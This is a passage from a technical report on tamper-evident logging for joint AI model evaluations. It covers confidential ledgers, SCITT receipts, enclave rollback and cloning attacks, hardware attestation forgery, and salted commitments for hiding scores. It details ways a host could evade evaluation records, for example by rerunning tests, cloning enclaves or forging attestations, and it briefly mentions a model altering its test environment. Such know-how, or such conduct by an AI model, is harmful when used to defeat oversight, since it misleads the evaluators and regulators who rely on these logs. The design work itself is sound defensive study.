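In a separate test with one node and one client, a write took 1.2 to 1.3 milliseconds, or 2.3 when the node also had to sign the Merkle root, which it did after every 100 entries. These times were measured only to the first reply, so they are a poor guide to how long an evaluator would wait for an entry to be committed on a network of several nodes. That wait depends partly on how often the primary signs. Frequent signing reduces throughput, but an evaluation log has so few entries that the primary could sign after each one.

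### Azure confidential ledger

Microsoft sells a hosted version called Azure confidential ledger. Microsoft runs each ledger on three or more identical nodes and accepts up to 1,800 new entries a second. Customers choose between a private and a public ledger when they create it, and cannot switch later. The keys follow CCF's general design:

| Key | Who holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Service key | The enclaves of all nodes | Identifies the ledger to its users |
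| Node key | One node's enclave | Identifies that node and signs Merkle roots |
| Ledger secret | The enclaves of all nodes | Encrypts private entries |
| Recovery shares | Members of the consortium | Recover the ledger secret after a disaster |

According to Microsoft's *Azure confidential ledger FAQ*, Azure's administrators cannot read data in the enclaves, and Microsoft has no access to user management after a customer creates a ledger. The FAQ lists recovery shares among the layers of encryption but does not name who holds them. Microsoft's monitoring starts recoveries automatically, which suggests that customers do not have to submit shares. Two rivals should ask who holds the shares before they store anything sensitive, because anyone with enough shares could decrypt the whole ledger.

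They should also ask who approves new code. In September 2026, Microsoft's product page still listed the option to add several parties as a consortium as coming "soon". Until then, the rivals would be users of the hosted ledger, not voting members, and would apparently have to leave code changes to Microsoft. Microsoft advertises that nobody, itself included, is "above" the ledger. That seems too strong if Microsoft alone decides which code runs next, because according to its own governance documentation, an operator with that power is inside the trust boundary.

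Users can at least check what code a ledger node is running now. Microsoft's *Authenticating Azure confidential ledger nodes* describes how to fetch the service certificate from a separate Microsoft server and verify a node's SGX attestation. The ledger supplies the list of trusted measurements, so a careful evaluator would compare the node's measurement with one obtained independently. Microsoft also advises against keeping the same service certificate indefinitely, because a recovery can change it. A recovery can also lose entries, so an evaluator should not accept a replacement certificate automatically.

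The customer's administrators can delete the ledger permanently. In a joint evaluation, whichever party opened the account would have this power. An evaluator that had saved its receipt for e2 could still prove that the entry had existed, but entries without saved receipts would be gone. A neutral institute should therefore own the account.

A separate service, Managed CCF, came closer to what two rivals need. Microsoft's *Overview of Azure Managed Confidential Consortium Framework* describes members agreeing on a constitution and approving changes to it. But Microsoft is withdrawing that service, has ended updates and support, and directs customers to Azure confidential ledger. Parties who want to vote on changes themselves now have to run the open-source framework or hire someone to run it. Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP* gives instructions for running it on AMD processors as well as Intel's.

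### An outside review of the code

CCF's security depends on its code being correct, so the quality of outside review matters. Between April and June 2025, the security company IOActive examined CCF and a ledger for software signatures that Microsoft had built on it. The review was done for Microsoft. IOActive's *Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) calls the security of both "robust" and reports four findings, only one of which affected security.

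That flaw was a typing error in the function that checks AMD attestation reports, so CCF did not validate them completely. IOActive rated the risk as medium and confirmed that Microsoft had fixed it. The error was small, but it mattered because CCF uses this check to determine whether a new node is a genuine enclave that may receive the ledger's keys.

IOActive's reviewers did not examine the hardware or the initial setup of a real ledger. They praised Microsoft's use of the formal language TLA+ to model how the nodes agree, but did not verify the models. They warn that someone who compromised both the enclave and the software at launch could make malicious changes later. Two rivals should therefore launch the ledger together, and each should check the first node's attestation before anyone uses the ledger.

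### Standards that make receipts portable

A regulator should be able to check a receipt without installing software for each kind of ledger. An IETF working group on supply chain integrity, transparency and trust (SCITT) has been standardising how this works. Its main document, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), appeared in June 2026 as RFC 9943. Birkholz and colleagues had software suppliers in mind, but the format accepts signed statements about anything.

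To log e2 under SCITT, the evaluator signs it and sends it to a transparency service, which could be a CCF ledger or an ordinary Merkle tree log. The service checks the signature, applies its registration policy, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. The evaluator attaches the receipt to the statement, and a regulator who knows the service's public key can check both offline. If the content is too sensitive to send, the evaluator can sign and submit only its hash. The evaluator can also register the same statement with several services and attach all their receipts.

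The service must also record its registration policy in the log, so auditors can see which rules applied to each entry. An evaluation service's policy could require both parties' approval for every start entry. The policy should also cover the order of entries, because otherwise readers can't assume that statements appear in the log in the order people signed them.

Registration with SCITT is voluntary. Birkholz and colleagues note that an issuer can submit some of its statements and withhold others, and they advise readers to reject statements without receipts. As with certificates, this rule would not by itself prevent unlogged evaluation runs.

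Two companion documents are close to publication. *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) describes the web requests for a transparency service, so that one program can work with services from different suppliers. The CCF profile covers receipts and builds on the general receipt format by Steele and colleagues, in which a number identifies the method for rebuilding the root. The number 1 stands for the tree of Laurie and colleagues, and 2 is the number requested for CCF's tree. In late November 2026, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the IETF's page tracking the group's work, listed the reference API in the RFC Editor's queue. The IETF's steering group was due to consider the CCF profile on 17 December.

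The same page lists dozens of related drafts, mostly by individuals. Many of them apply SCITT to records of AI agents' actions, and one applies it to evaluation criteria registered before a run.

### Witnesses or enclaves

Both designs aim to give all readers a single history, but they depend on different parties:

| | Witnessed public log | Confidential ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what must be trustworthy | Enough of the witnesses | The chip and its maker, the reviewed code, and the members who approve changes |
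| What the operator can read | Every entry submitted in plain text | Public entries, and the timing and size of private ones |
| How the operator can suppress an entry | By reading it and refusing to add it | By blocking its sender or stopping the nodes |
| What happens when the parties disagree | Withheld cosignatures can halt the log | The constitution decides, and recording continues meanwhile |

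A broken enclave is worse than colluding witnesses, who can help an operator split the log but never see its contents. In their CCF profile, Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised the hardware could produce conflicting versions of the ledger. The attacker could also extract the ledger secret and decrypt files copied years earlier. The parties should therefore keep weights and questions out of a confidential ledger and record only their hashes.

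Two companies in the same country may both be willing to trust Intel or AMD, but rival states may not be, since both manufacturers are American and the ledger's members can't change who made the chip by voting. If a log uses witnesses instead, each state can rely on its own witness, but each can then block the log. In an ordinary disagreement, a CCF member can't block the ledger, but whoever runs most of the nodes can halt it.

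The parties could also combine the two designs by keeping the private details in a confidential ledger and adding each signed CCF root to a public witnessed log. Each root would be an ordinary log entry, because CCF's tree computes hashes by a different rule and existing witnesses could not check it directly. If an operator then restarted the ledger from a copy made before e2, the witnessed log would still contain a later root, and an auditor could see that the restarted ledger did not match it.

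## Rollback, cloning and broken hardware

Restarting a ledger from a copy made before e2 is a rollback. Any enclave that keeps its records on a disk is vulnerable to rollback, because the hardware protects an enclave only while it runs. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman warn in *TEE Is Not a Healer* that once the power is off, somebody can replace the stored part of a program's state with an older version without being detected.

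Enclaves save their state by sealing it, which means encrypting it with a key that the processor derives from a secret in the chip and from the enclave's measurement. Only the same software on the same machine can open a sealed file. After a crash, the new enclave requests the file from the operating system, decrypts it and resumes from the saved state. Decryption proves that the file is genuine but not that it is the latest, because the enclave sealed older files with the same key. The host controls the disk and can supply any of these files, and the new enclave has no record of later events in memory because the crash erased it.

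A running enclave can keep a hash of the disk's contents in memory and reject an old file. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker can get round this by crashing the enclave first. The restarted enclave cannot distinguish the rollback from an ordinary crash.

### How a run disappears

Suppose the enclave that runs the tests also stores the test record on its disk. In state s0, it has registered only the plan.

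```
no attack:  s0 --run 1 aborted--> s1 --run 2 completed--> s2
            record: two runs, one of them aborted

rollback:   s0 --run 1 aborted--> s1
            (host stops the enclave and restarts it from s0)
            s0 --run 2 completed--> s2'
            record: one run, completed
```

The second record is false, although the approved software wrote it and genuine hardware attested to that software. A rollback also resets any limit on the number of runs. *Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, describes the same attack on the messaging service Signal, which lets users back up secret keys under a short PIN and uses a stored counter to limit wrong guesses. A dishonest cloud provider could guess a few times, crash the service, restore the old counter and guess again.

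Cloning needs no crash. The host launches two copies of the enclave from the same saved state:

```
           +--> enclave A:  s0 --run 1, bad score---> s1
saved s0 --+                record A: one run, failed
           |
           +--> enclave B:  s0 --run 2, good score--> s1'
                            record B: one run, passed
```

Both copies have the same measurement. If the key for signing records is part of the saved state, both histories also carry valid signatures from the same key, and the host can show one to the evaluator and the other to the regulator. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel acknowledges having no mechanism for distinguishing two SGX enclaves running the same program on the same machine.

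An enclave that saves no state cannot be rolled back, but a host can still clone it. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel et al., 2024) gives the example of a blockchain in which each participant's enclave does a useful task and then draws a random number to decide whether that participant may add the next block. A participant who starts several enclaves gets several draws and submits the best. A model owner can do the same by rerunning a noisy safety test and submitting the best result.

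Their remedy is for each enclave to generate a new key at launch and never save it, and for outsiders to agree in advance which key to accept. The boot-time key in an evaluation's start entry can be that key, provided the log accepts only one for each authorised run.

### Hardware counters

The oldest defence against rollback is a monotonic counter, a number kept in hardware that software can raise but nobody can lower. The enclave raises the counter whenever it saves its state and seals the new value inside the file. On restart it compares the two, and if the counter is ahead of the file, the file is stale and the enclave stops. Hartono, Brito and Fetzer (2024), in *CRISP*, compare four kinds:

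| Counter | Number of writes it allows | Time per write |
|---|---|---|
| Built into early SGX platforms | 1.05 million | 80–250 ms |
| Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip | 300,000 to 1.4 million | about 25 ms |
| Protected area of an eMMC flash card | 4.3 billion | about 20 ms |
| ROTE, a service on four servers | Unlimited | 1–3 ms |

These limits are serious for a busy database but not for an evaluation log. If a run leaves six entries, even a counter that wears out after 300,000 writes lasts for 50,000 runs. Finding a counter is the bigger problem. Briongos and colleagues say that SGX has none in the cloud, and Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, say that Intel TDX and AMD SEV, the technologies used for joint evaluations, lack one. Counters can also lock out an honest host. If the machine crashes after writing the file but before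 raising the counter, the values disagree and the program will not start.

A counter alone does not stop cloning, because a host can launch two enclaves from the newest file and the value will match for both. It can help if the software checks it at the right moments. In the Proof of Luck protocol, each enclave raises the counter before drawing a random number and checks it again afterwards. If several clones run together, all but one will read a changed value.

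Briongos and colleagues had earlier built CloneBuster, which detects clones without a counter. Each enclave repeatedly times its reads from a section of the processor's cache that any copy of the same program would also use, and delays reveal a copy. In tests, the tool scored up to 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed clones and false alarms. But it detects only copies running at the same time on one machine, so it would not catch a host rerunning the test an hour later.

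### Other machines that remember

If one machine can't be sure what it has forgotten, others can remember for it. *ROTE* proposed that several processors help each other in this way, and Nimble develops the idea into a cloud service. Nimble relies on small programs called endorsers, which run in enclaves on different machines and keep the latest state of a ledger in memory:

1. The application signs its new state together with the next position in the ledger, and appends both.
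2. The endorsers update the latest entry they hold. They have no command for going back.
3. After a restart, the application sends Nimble a fresh random number.
4. A quorum of endorsers signs that number together with the latest entry.
5. The application accepts its stored state only if the state matches what the endorsers signed.

The random number prevents the provider from replaying an old answer. The fixed positions also help against cloning, because two clones cannot both write entry 5. But this check does not catch a clone that gives its host a score without writing anything.

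Angel and colleagues found that Nimble handled about 50,000 requests a second, each in under 3 milliseconds, when it kept its data in memory. With storage in several regions, it handled about 3,000 writes a second, still far more than an evaluation log needs, and each write took 30 milliseconds. Nimble can also replace its endorsers over time. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) calls this ability critical for production systems and says ROTE lacks it. The provider can still shut down all the endorsers, because Nimble does not try to guarantee availability against a dishonest provider.

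Another option is to run the whole ledger on several enclaves that must agree. Ordinary replication is not enough, because it assumes that a node keeps what it has confirmed. Suppose nodes A and B confirm e2 before it reaches C. If the host then restarts B from a file saved before e2, B and C form a majority in which neither node has e2. Dinis adapted two widely used replication protocols to tolerate nodes that lose confirmed data in this way, and found that the adapted versions ran as fast as the originals.

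CCF, the framework behind Microsoft's ledger, runs its agreement protocol inside the enclaves. According to Wilde and colleagues, a client can expose an outdated clone by comparing the clone's view number with one it already has. A regulator connecting for the first time has no earlier number to compare. Wilde and colleagues also object that this design puts a lot of complicated code inside the enclave, where a mistake can undermine everything else. Angel and colleagues kept their endorsers small for the same reason, and proved the core protocol correct with a program verifier.

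The users of an enclave can also keep track of its state themselves. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes a protocol in which each client learns when a chosen number of other clients, typically a majority, have acknowledged its request. This resembles witness cosigning, but Wilde and colleagues note that the clients have to be online and trust each other. A model owner and an evaluator do not meet the second requirement.

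### What surveys of real designs found

Wilde and colleagues examined 29 blockchain platforms that use enclaves. Five were vulnerable, four to cloning alone and one to both cloning and rollback. Three of the vulnerable platforms (Phala, Ten and the Secret Network) were already running or had at least a public test network. On Phala, a host could run two copies of a contract under the same address and choose which one answered a query, so a user could receive an outdated answer without any sign of a problem. On Ten, a host could start extra enclaves to improve its chances of proposing the next batch of transactions.

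Briongos and colleagues looked at 72 SGX applications of all kinds and found 14 open to cloning:

| Among the 14 applications open to cloning | Number |
|---|---|
| No protection against rollback or cloning | 11 |
| A monotonic counter that stops rollback but not cloning | 3 |

Seven of the 11 without protection save no state, so rollback does not threaten them. Databases did worst, with nine of 14 vulnerable. This is a bad sign for evaluation records, because a log is a kind of database and all its readers must see the same contents.

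Neither count estimates how common the problem is in industry. Both surveys started from curated lists, many of the entries are research prototypes, and the larger survey left out projects without proper documentation. Its judgements are also based largely on published designs, which can look safer than the running system. It lists Phala as protected against cloning, although Wilde and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the larger survey, had found a cloning attack on Phala. Two rivals should therefore have someone try to clone their actual system before they rely on it.

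### Detecting a rollback or recovering from it

Chu and colleagues distinguish rollback detection from rollback resistance. A system with rollback detection always notices a rollback and never works from stale data, but it may have lost data and be unable to continue, so an attacker can still use a rollback to deny service. A system with rollback resistance always recovers to a state that it could have reached without the attack, and can continue from there.

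An evaluation log must detect rollback, because continuing from stale data is worse than stopping. If a rival controls the machines, the log must also resist rollback, because with detection alone the host could destroy the only copy of the latest entries. Everyone would know that entries were missing, but not how many aborts they recorded.

Resisting rollback requires a surviving copy somewhere else. Rollbaccine, a system by Chu and colleagues, copies disk writes to other machines and restores lost data from them after a restart, without changes to the application. It slowed most test workloads by no more than 19%, but cut throughput by 71% on a simulated mail server that constantly forces data to disk. An evaluation log is small enough that both rivals could keep a full copy.

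Even rollback resistance does not protect an entry that the software has not yet saved. If an enclave starts a run and writes e1 a minute later, the host can crash the enclave within that minute and leave the run unrecorded without a rollback.

Some rollbacks are legitimate. An evaluator who finds a bug in new grading code might want to return to the previous version, but a system that treats every rollback as an attack would block this. Burke and colleagues propose REBOUND, in which a separate trusted program handles every change of state. The program permits a rollback only if a policy allows it, and records in a tamper-evident log who requested the rollback, why, and what changed. Administrators can also mark old versions as ineligible to prevent rollbacks to ones with known flaws.

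In tests on software releases, REBOUND added less than a second to simple builds and under 5% to complex ones. It still needs a trusted counter, either in a security chip or from a service like Nimble. A joint evaluation could use the rule that going back to old code adds a log entry and never removes one. Runs graded with the faulty code would then stay in the log, along with the reason for discarding their scores.

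### Attacks on the hardware itself

All these defences assume that the enclave's hardware works as intended. Angel and colleagues, like Chu and colleagues, explicitly exclude attackers who tamper with the machine, and since 2025 researchers have shown how much the defences depend on that exclusion.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe extracting attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers, using equipment that cost under $1,000. Anyone with such a key can sign a report containing any measurement, even for a machine with no protection. The team also ran work unprotected while passing Nvidia's attestation check with a report from a different computer. On AMD's current server chips, they extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine.

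*DDRop*, a second attack, which De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) disclosed in September 2026, makes a running machine read old data from its own memory as if it were new. The parts cost $159, and the attacker needs brief physical access to the server and control of its software. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because server chips do not check that encrypted data is current. On Intel TDX, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one, and the chip's firmware issued a valid report for it. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), they read another machine's memory only in TDX's default mode. The forged measurement also works in the stricter optional mode.

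DDRop matters for rollback because services like Nimble keep the latest state in memory so that nobody can replace it with an older one. Nobody has published such an attack on Nimble, but an endorser in an attacker's building no longer seems a reliable place to keep that state.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the TEE.fail research extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, and maintains that such physical attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, no microcode update can fix the memory encryption in current chips. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls physical attacks out of scope and states that AMD plans no mitigations. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a different attack that also required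 physical access.

### When a rival owns the building

For many customers, the manufacturers' position is reasonable. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at a blockchain company that uses enclaves, describes the armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. An outsider would struggle to get past these controls, and even an insider would probably need accomplices, who might reveal the attack.

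But if the model owner also owns the data centre, the guards work for the model owner. The owner could forge an attestation, receive the evaluator's prompts on an unprotected machine, and run them as often as it liked. The risk of a whistleblower may still deter a large company. This deterrent would be weaker between rival states, because a government can compel a company on its territory to give it access and forbid the company to tell anyone.

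Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying that a machine is in a secure location, or accepting only specific processors known to be in one. Intel has published a scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a given processor. The essay calls it the most important near-term development, although the tools for it had not yet shipped. An evaluator could use such a statement to check that a machine is in Google's custody, but this would not reassure an evaluator who distrusts Google. Two rivals would do better to rent the machine from a company that neither controls, or to put it in a room that both guard.

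### Adding signatures from outside

Enclaves and witnesses can both fail, but for different reasons, so a confidential ledger can have outside witnesses cosign its checkpoints. Readers can then refuse any checkpoint that lacks enough cosignatures. If the ledger runs on CCF, the witnesses instead cosign the separate log that holds the ledger's roots.

| | Enough honest witnesses | Too many dishonest witnesses |
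|---|---|---|
| **Sound hardware** | One history, private contents | One history, because the ledger's code won't sign a second; private contents |
| **Broken hardware** | One history up to the last cosigned checkpoint; readable contents | A history that the operator can rewrite; readable contents |

An operator could roll back an entry that witnesses have cosigned only by breaking the hardware and corrupting enough witnesses to defeat the quorum rule. A stolen attestation key would not be enough by itself, because honest witnesses would still reject the shorter history.

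The upper right cell depends on the ledger having its own defence against rollback, such as agreement among several nodes. If the ledger simply resumed from whatever file the host supplied, dishonest witnesses would be enough for a rollback to succeed. Witnesses also need to be independent of the ledger's hardware, since one that runs in an enclave in the same rival's building could fail along with the ledger. A witness can itself be rolled back if its operator restores it from an old backup, and it might then cosign a conflicting history. The operator should retire the old key after any such restore.

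Even in the lower left cell, the operator can drop entries that no witness has yet covered, which is another reason to collect cosignatures after every event. The operator can also add false entries. With a forged attestation, it could log a flawless run that happened on an unprotected machine, and the witnesses would sign because they check only that the log has grown.

Cosignatures don't keep private entries secret once somebody has broken the hardware. The essay on physical integrity observes that adding independent operators strengthens integrity but weakens confidentiality, because each operator that holds a secret is another place it can leak from. If the owner, the evaluator and an institute each run a CCF node, one of them can't easily change the history alone. But every node holds the ledger secret, so that operator may need to break only the machine in its own building to read all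 the private entries.

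## Recording an event without revealing its contents

The parties should write log entries that would be safe to publish, in case somebody breaks an enclave. Each entry should commit to what happened without revealing it. Logging a hash of each secret does not work for most of what an evaluation log has to record, even though nobody can run a hash function backwards.

### Why a plain hash is not enough

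Suppose run 2 ends with a score of 83, and e5 contains H("83"). A reader can recover the score by computing H("0") through H("100") and checking which of the 101 results matches. A pass/fail verdict takes at most two tries. Adding guessable details to the hash doesn't help much. If it also covers the time the run ended, to the second, and the reader knows the day, there are about 8.7 million combinations, which a laptop can try in seconds.

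Signatures leak in the same way. If the evaluator signs "run 2 scored 83" and publishes only the signature, readers can find the score by testing each possible one against the signature with the evaluator's public key.

*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2025) proposes audit records in which every field is a hash. Kao proves that nobody can make one record fit two different events, but does not prove that the records keep an event's contents secret. The algorithm adds nothing random before hashing, so someone could read a field with few possible values by hashing each value and comparing the results.

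A plain hash hides the contents of a long, unpredictable document because nobody could guess the text word for word. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes a public ledger of software flaws found by its Claude models. Until the software's maintainers know about a flaw, the ledger shows only a date and the hash of a document that includes a technical description and steps to reproduce the flaw. Model weights and question sets are also long, but a plain hash would let anyone with a copy recognise them. If an owner submitted an open model, or an evaluator used a public practice set, any reader could find out.

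### Commitments

The remedy is to hash the secret together with a random number, called a salt:

```
commitment = H(salt || value)
```

The log stores the commitment, and the salt and value stay private. To open the commitment, the holder gives the salt and value to the recipient, who recomputes the hash. A good commitment is hiding, meaning nobody can feasibly learn anything about the value from it, and binding, meaning its author can't feasibly open it to a different value later.

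The contents stay hidden only if the salt is hard to guess. If the salt is 256 random bits, an attacker making 10^18 guesses a second would need about 10^51 years to try every possibility. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell), an internet standard for revealing parts of a signed document, recommends at least 128 bits, so using 256 adds a generous margin and takes only 16 more bytes. The standard also requires a new salt for every value, because otherwise anyone who learned the salt for one field could guess the others.

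Binding depends on the hash function and on an unambiguous format. If salts could vary in length, an owner who had committed to a score of 83 could move the 8 to the end of the salt and open the same commitment as a 3. A fixed salt length prevents this. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026) also puts the item's name and version inside the hash. An evaluation log could include the run number and field name in the hash, so that nobody could present a commitment from run 1 as the score of run 2.

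The enclave should choose the salts itself. A host that chose them could test guesses against every commitment in the log.

### A keyserver that hides its users

Salted commitments don't work well for names, because the same name looks different each time and readers couldn't find all the entries about one model. The keyserver that Valsorda presented in December 2025 had this problem with email addresses. Its log links each address to an encryption key, and users have to be able to find every key that the server ever published for their address. But spammers could use a public list of addresses, and anyone could easily work out the addresses behind plain hashes by guessing.

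He replaced each address with the output of a verifiable random function (VRF), a hash function with a private and a public key. Only the holder of the private key can compute the output for a given input. The holder can also produce a proof that the output is correct, which anyone who knows the input and the public key can check. Each input has only one valid output, so the server can't file one user's keys under two outputs without detection. Strangers can still ask the server about one address at a time, but the server can limit how often they ask.

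Valsorda's second change was to log a hash of each encryption key instead of the key. Someone might otherwise disguise an offensive message as a key, and nobody can remove it from an append-only log. The finished entry is always 96 bytes long:

```
VRF(email address) || SHA-256(encryption key)
```

The server keeps the original keys in an ordinary database and gives them to users who want to check their history. It saves each key there before it writes the log entry. If it wrote the log entry first and crashed before saving the key, the log would contain a hash with no known original. As Valsorda points out, a lost original would look exactly like a malicious key that the server refused to show.

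An unsalted hash is safe in the second half of the entry because encryption keys are random. If an evaluation log used the same format for scores, it would reveal all of them, because anyone could hash each possible score and look for a match.

### Names, runs and results in an evaluation log

| Item | Why a plain hash is unsafe | What the entry should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Model and test set names | The likely names fit on a short list | VRF output |
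| Run number | Small numbers are easy to guess | VRF output for the model, test set and run number together |
| Weights, questions and code | Anyone with a copy can recognise them | Salted commitment |
| Score, verdict or reason for an abort | There are few possible values | Salted commitment |
| Enclave's boot-time key | It is safe, because the key is random | The key itself |

The keyserver always gives the same output for the same address, so an outsider can count how often a user changed keys without knowing who the user is. McMillion and Linker feed a version number into the function along with the name, so successive versions have unrelated outputs. The run number serves the same purpose, so the public would see only unrelated strings.

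A regulator could still count the runs by asking the holder of the VRF's private key for the outputs and proofs for runs 1, 2 and 3, then looking for those outputs in the log. If the log contains the first two outputs but not the third, there were two runs, provided that the enclaves number runs without gaps and every run is logged.

The parties should agree on one exact name, because "Model-4" and "model 4" would have unrelated outputs and a host could split its failures between them. Valsorda's server handles a similar problem by removing surrounding spaces from each address and converting it to lowercase before using it, since users are unlikely to check every variant. The name should also identify the product line, not one set of weights. Otherwise, Meta's 27 variants on Chatbot Arena would have counted as 27 models with one run each.

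Neither rival should hold the VRF key alone. Valsorda notes that his server can honour a deletion request by refusing to answer queries about an address, so that nobody new can find that user's entries. A model owner could use the same power to hide its aborted runs. A neutral institute could hold the key instead, or a confidential ledger could keep it inside its enclaves.

### Commitments or encrypted entries

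The other way to hide an entry's contents is to put them in a confidential ledger's private tables. The two methods differ mainly in who can open the entry.

| | Commitment in a public log | Encrypted entry in a confidential ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Who can open it | Anyone holding its salt and value | The ledger's enclaves, or enough members with recovery shares |
| When | At any time, even after the log has closed | While the ledger runs, or after a recovery |
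| If one party refuses to open it | It stays closed unless someone else has a copy | The ledger can open it anyway, if its rules allow |
| If the secret is lost | Nobody can open that entry | Nobody can open any private entry |
| If the secret leaks | One value becomes readable | Every private entry becomes readable |

Commitments limit the damage from a leak, but they require the parties to store many salts securely. McMillion and Linker allow a log to derive its salts from one secret key. This makes backups easier, but a leak of that key could expose every guessable value. Independent salts seem better for an evaluation with a few dozen fields.

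Refusal to open a commitment is the bigger problem. If only the model owner has the salt for a bad score, the owner can claim to have lost it, and nobody could prove otherwise. The agreement should therefore treat a commitment that nobody can open as if it held the worst possible value. A missing score would count as a fail, and an aborted run with a missing reason would count as a full try.

A neutral institute can protect an honest party from this rule by acting as custodian of the salt and the value. Following Valsorda's sequence, the enclave would save both before it writes the entry. But neither rival may see the result until the log has confirmed the entry, so the enclave should encrypt the salt and the value for the institute. The institute's key should be kept outside the ledger's enclaves, or the same hardware attack would expose everything again.

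*Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026) explains that a log can comply with a legal demand for erasure by deleting the salt and the value. The commitment stays in the tree, and every proof still works, but nobody can recover the value. Two companies could agree to delete their scores this way once the period for disputes has ended.

### Opening one field to an adjudicator

Suppose the owner says that run 2 passed, the evaluator disagrees, and neither wants to reveal the exact score. They can settle this if the enclave committed to each field separately:

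1. Before writing e5, the enclave makes one commitment for the verdict, another for the score, and so on. It signs the list of commitments.
2. The log stores the signed list.
3. In the dispute, the evaluator gives the adjudicator the salt, the field's name and the value for the verdict alone.
4. The adjudicator recomputes the hash, finds it in the list, and checks the enclave's signature and the inclusion proof for e5.

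This is essentially Fett and colleagues' method, which is mainly used in digital identity. It lets a person prove a date of birth from a signed credential without showing an address. Fett and colleagues warn that the number of hashes can also reveal information. If e5 had an extra field only when a model had tried to alter its test environment, readers could spot such runs by counting the hashes. To hide the difference, Fett and colleagues recommend adding decoys, which are hashes of random numbers, and shuffling the order, though each decoy makes the record a little longer.

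The adjudicator should choose which fields and entries to open, because the owner could open only the one good run. Anyone who sees an opening can verify it, so an adjudicator who leaks a score can also prove that it matches the record.

Anthropic's ledger shows the limits of using a single hash for a whole document. It publishes a flaw's severity once a report has gone to the maintainers, but reveals the document only when the disclosure period ends. Until then, readers can't check the published severity against the hash. A separate commitment to the severity would let them check it. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing the flaw, the entry shows only its hash, date and new status. This is reasonable for a list of bugs, many of which turn out to be duplicates. In an evaluation log, a withdrawn entry could record an abort, so an adjudicator must still be able to open it.

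### Which hashes belong together

An adjudicator also has to know that the score belongs to the agreed model, questions and rules. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designs such a record for a public agency that uses a language model to help assess funding applications. The agency keeps its model and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't write for them. An enclave signs these items together:

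| Item in the record | What an auditor can detect with it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the application as submitted | The agency assessed a different file |
| Hash of the text after software removed hidden content | The cleaning also removed legitimate material |
| Hash of the full input, including instructions and scoring rules | Somebody changed the instructions |
| Hash of the output, and the output itself | Somebody edited the assessment afterwards |
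| Measurement and attestation | A different model or set of rules was loaded |
| Timestamp from an outside authority | Somebody backdated the assessment |

The agency also publishes a signed list of the approved hashes in a transparency log in advance, so it can't change its policy retroactively. The registered plan in e0 would serve the same purpose for a joint evaluation.

Two rivals could adopt the list of items but not the format, because the hashes have no salts and the record in the audit log contains the output in plain text. The record also has no run number, so an agency could apparently assess one application three times and log only the assessment it preferred, and each record would pass every check.

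### What outsiders can still learn

Even if every field is a perfect commitment, a reader can still see how many entries there are and when they arrived. McMillion acknowledges that an outside auditor of a key log learns the number of changes, their order and their approximate times. In an evaluation log, a reader can work out from the times how long each run took, and can tell from six entries on a Tuesday night that someone was testing then.

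A signature can reveal who signed an entry, and the signer's identity can hint at the entry's contents. Fett and colleagues give the example of a cancer research institute that issues only one type of credential, so its name alone suggests the holder's illness. Similarly, if an institute known for biological weapons research signs an entry, readers can guess the subject of the test. To prevent this, the log could publish only its own signature and keep the institute's inside a cryptographic commitment.

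Each of the available remedies has a cost:

| Remedy | What it hides | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size entries | The length of the contents | Padding, and somewhere else to keep long explanations |
| Heartbeat entries at regular intervals | The number and times of real events | A wait for the next slot, and a log that grows when idle |
| Batching | The exact time of each event | Delay, and no protection for entries until the batch goes in |
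| Private log with public checkpoints | The entries themselves | Outsiders cannot act as monitors, and still see the log's size |

Fixed-size entries are the easiest of these to justify. Kao uses them because longer records in a medical log may indicate scans or lengthy clinical notes. Hashes have the same length, so an entry with eight 32-byte fields takes 256 bytes whether it records a clean start or a complicated failure.

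A heartbeat entry is one that the log adds on schedule even if nothing has happened. It contains commitments to "no event" and a random string in place of the VRF output, so outsiders can't distinguish it from a real entry. One entry every five minutes comes to 105,120 a year, which takes only about 27 MB at 256 bytes each. But a run with six entries would need at least 25 minutes to record them all. With a slot every ten seconds, it would need less than a minute, but each witness would then receive 8,640 cosignature requests a day, six times the rate that Valsorda registered for his keyserver.

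McMillion warns that fake entries may make up a substantial part of a log and that operators will need to prune old data. The operator of an evaluation log should prune carefully, because once the salt of a heartbeat is deleted, nobody can prove that the entry wasn't an aborted run.

Heartbeats written by the test enclave can also help settle disputes. If a host says the machine failed while loading the weights, but the enclave kept writing heartbeats for another 40 minutes, that claim is hard to believe. The heartbeats would reveal the length of the run unless they used the same regular slots as all other entries.

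Log software often collects several entries and adds them to the log in one batch, but this suits evaluations poorly. Valsorda turned batching off because his users were waiting for a reply. A nightly batch would hide the hour of each run, but a dishonest operator could remove the record of an aborted run before the batch was added. The parties can instead exchange checkpoints after every event and publish only one a day.

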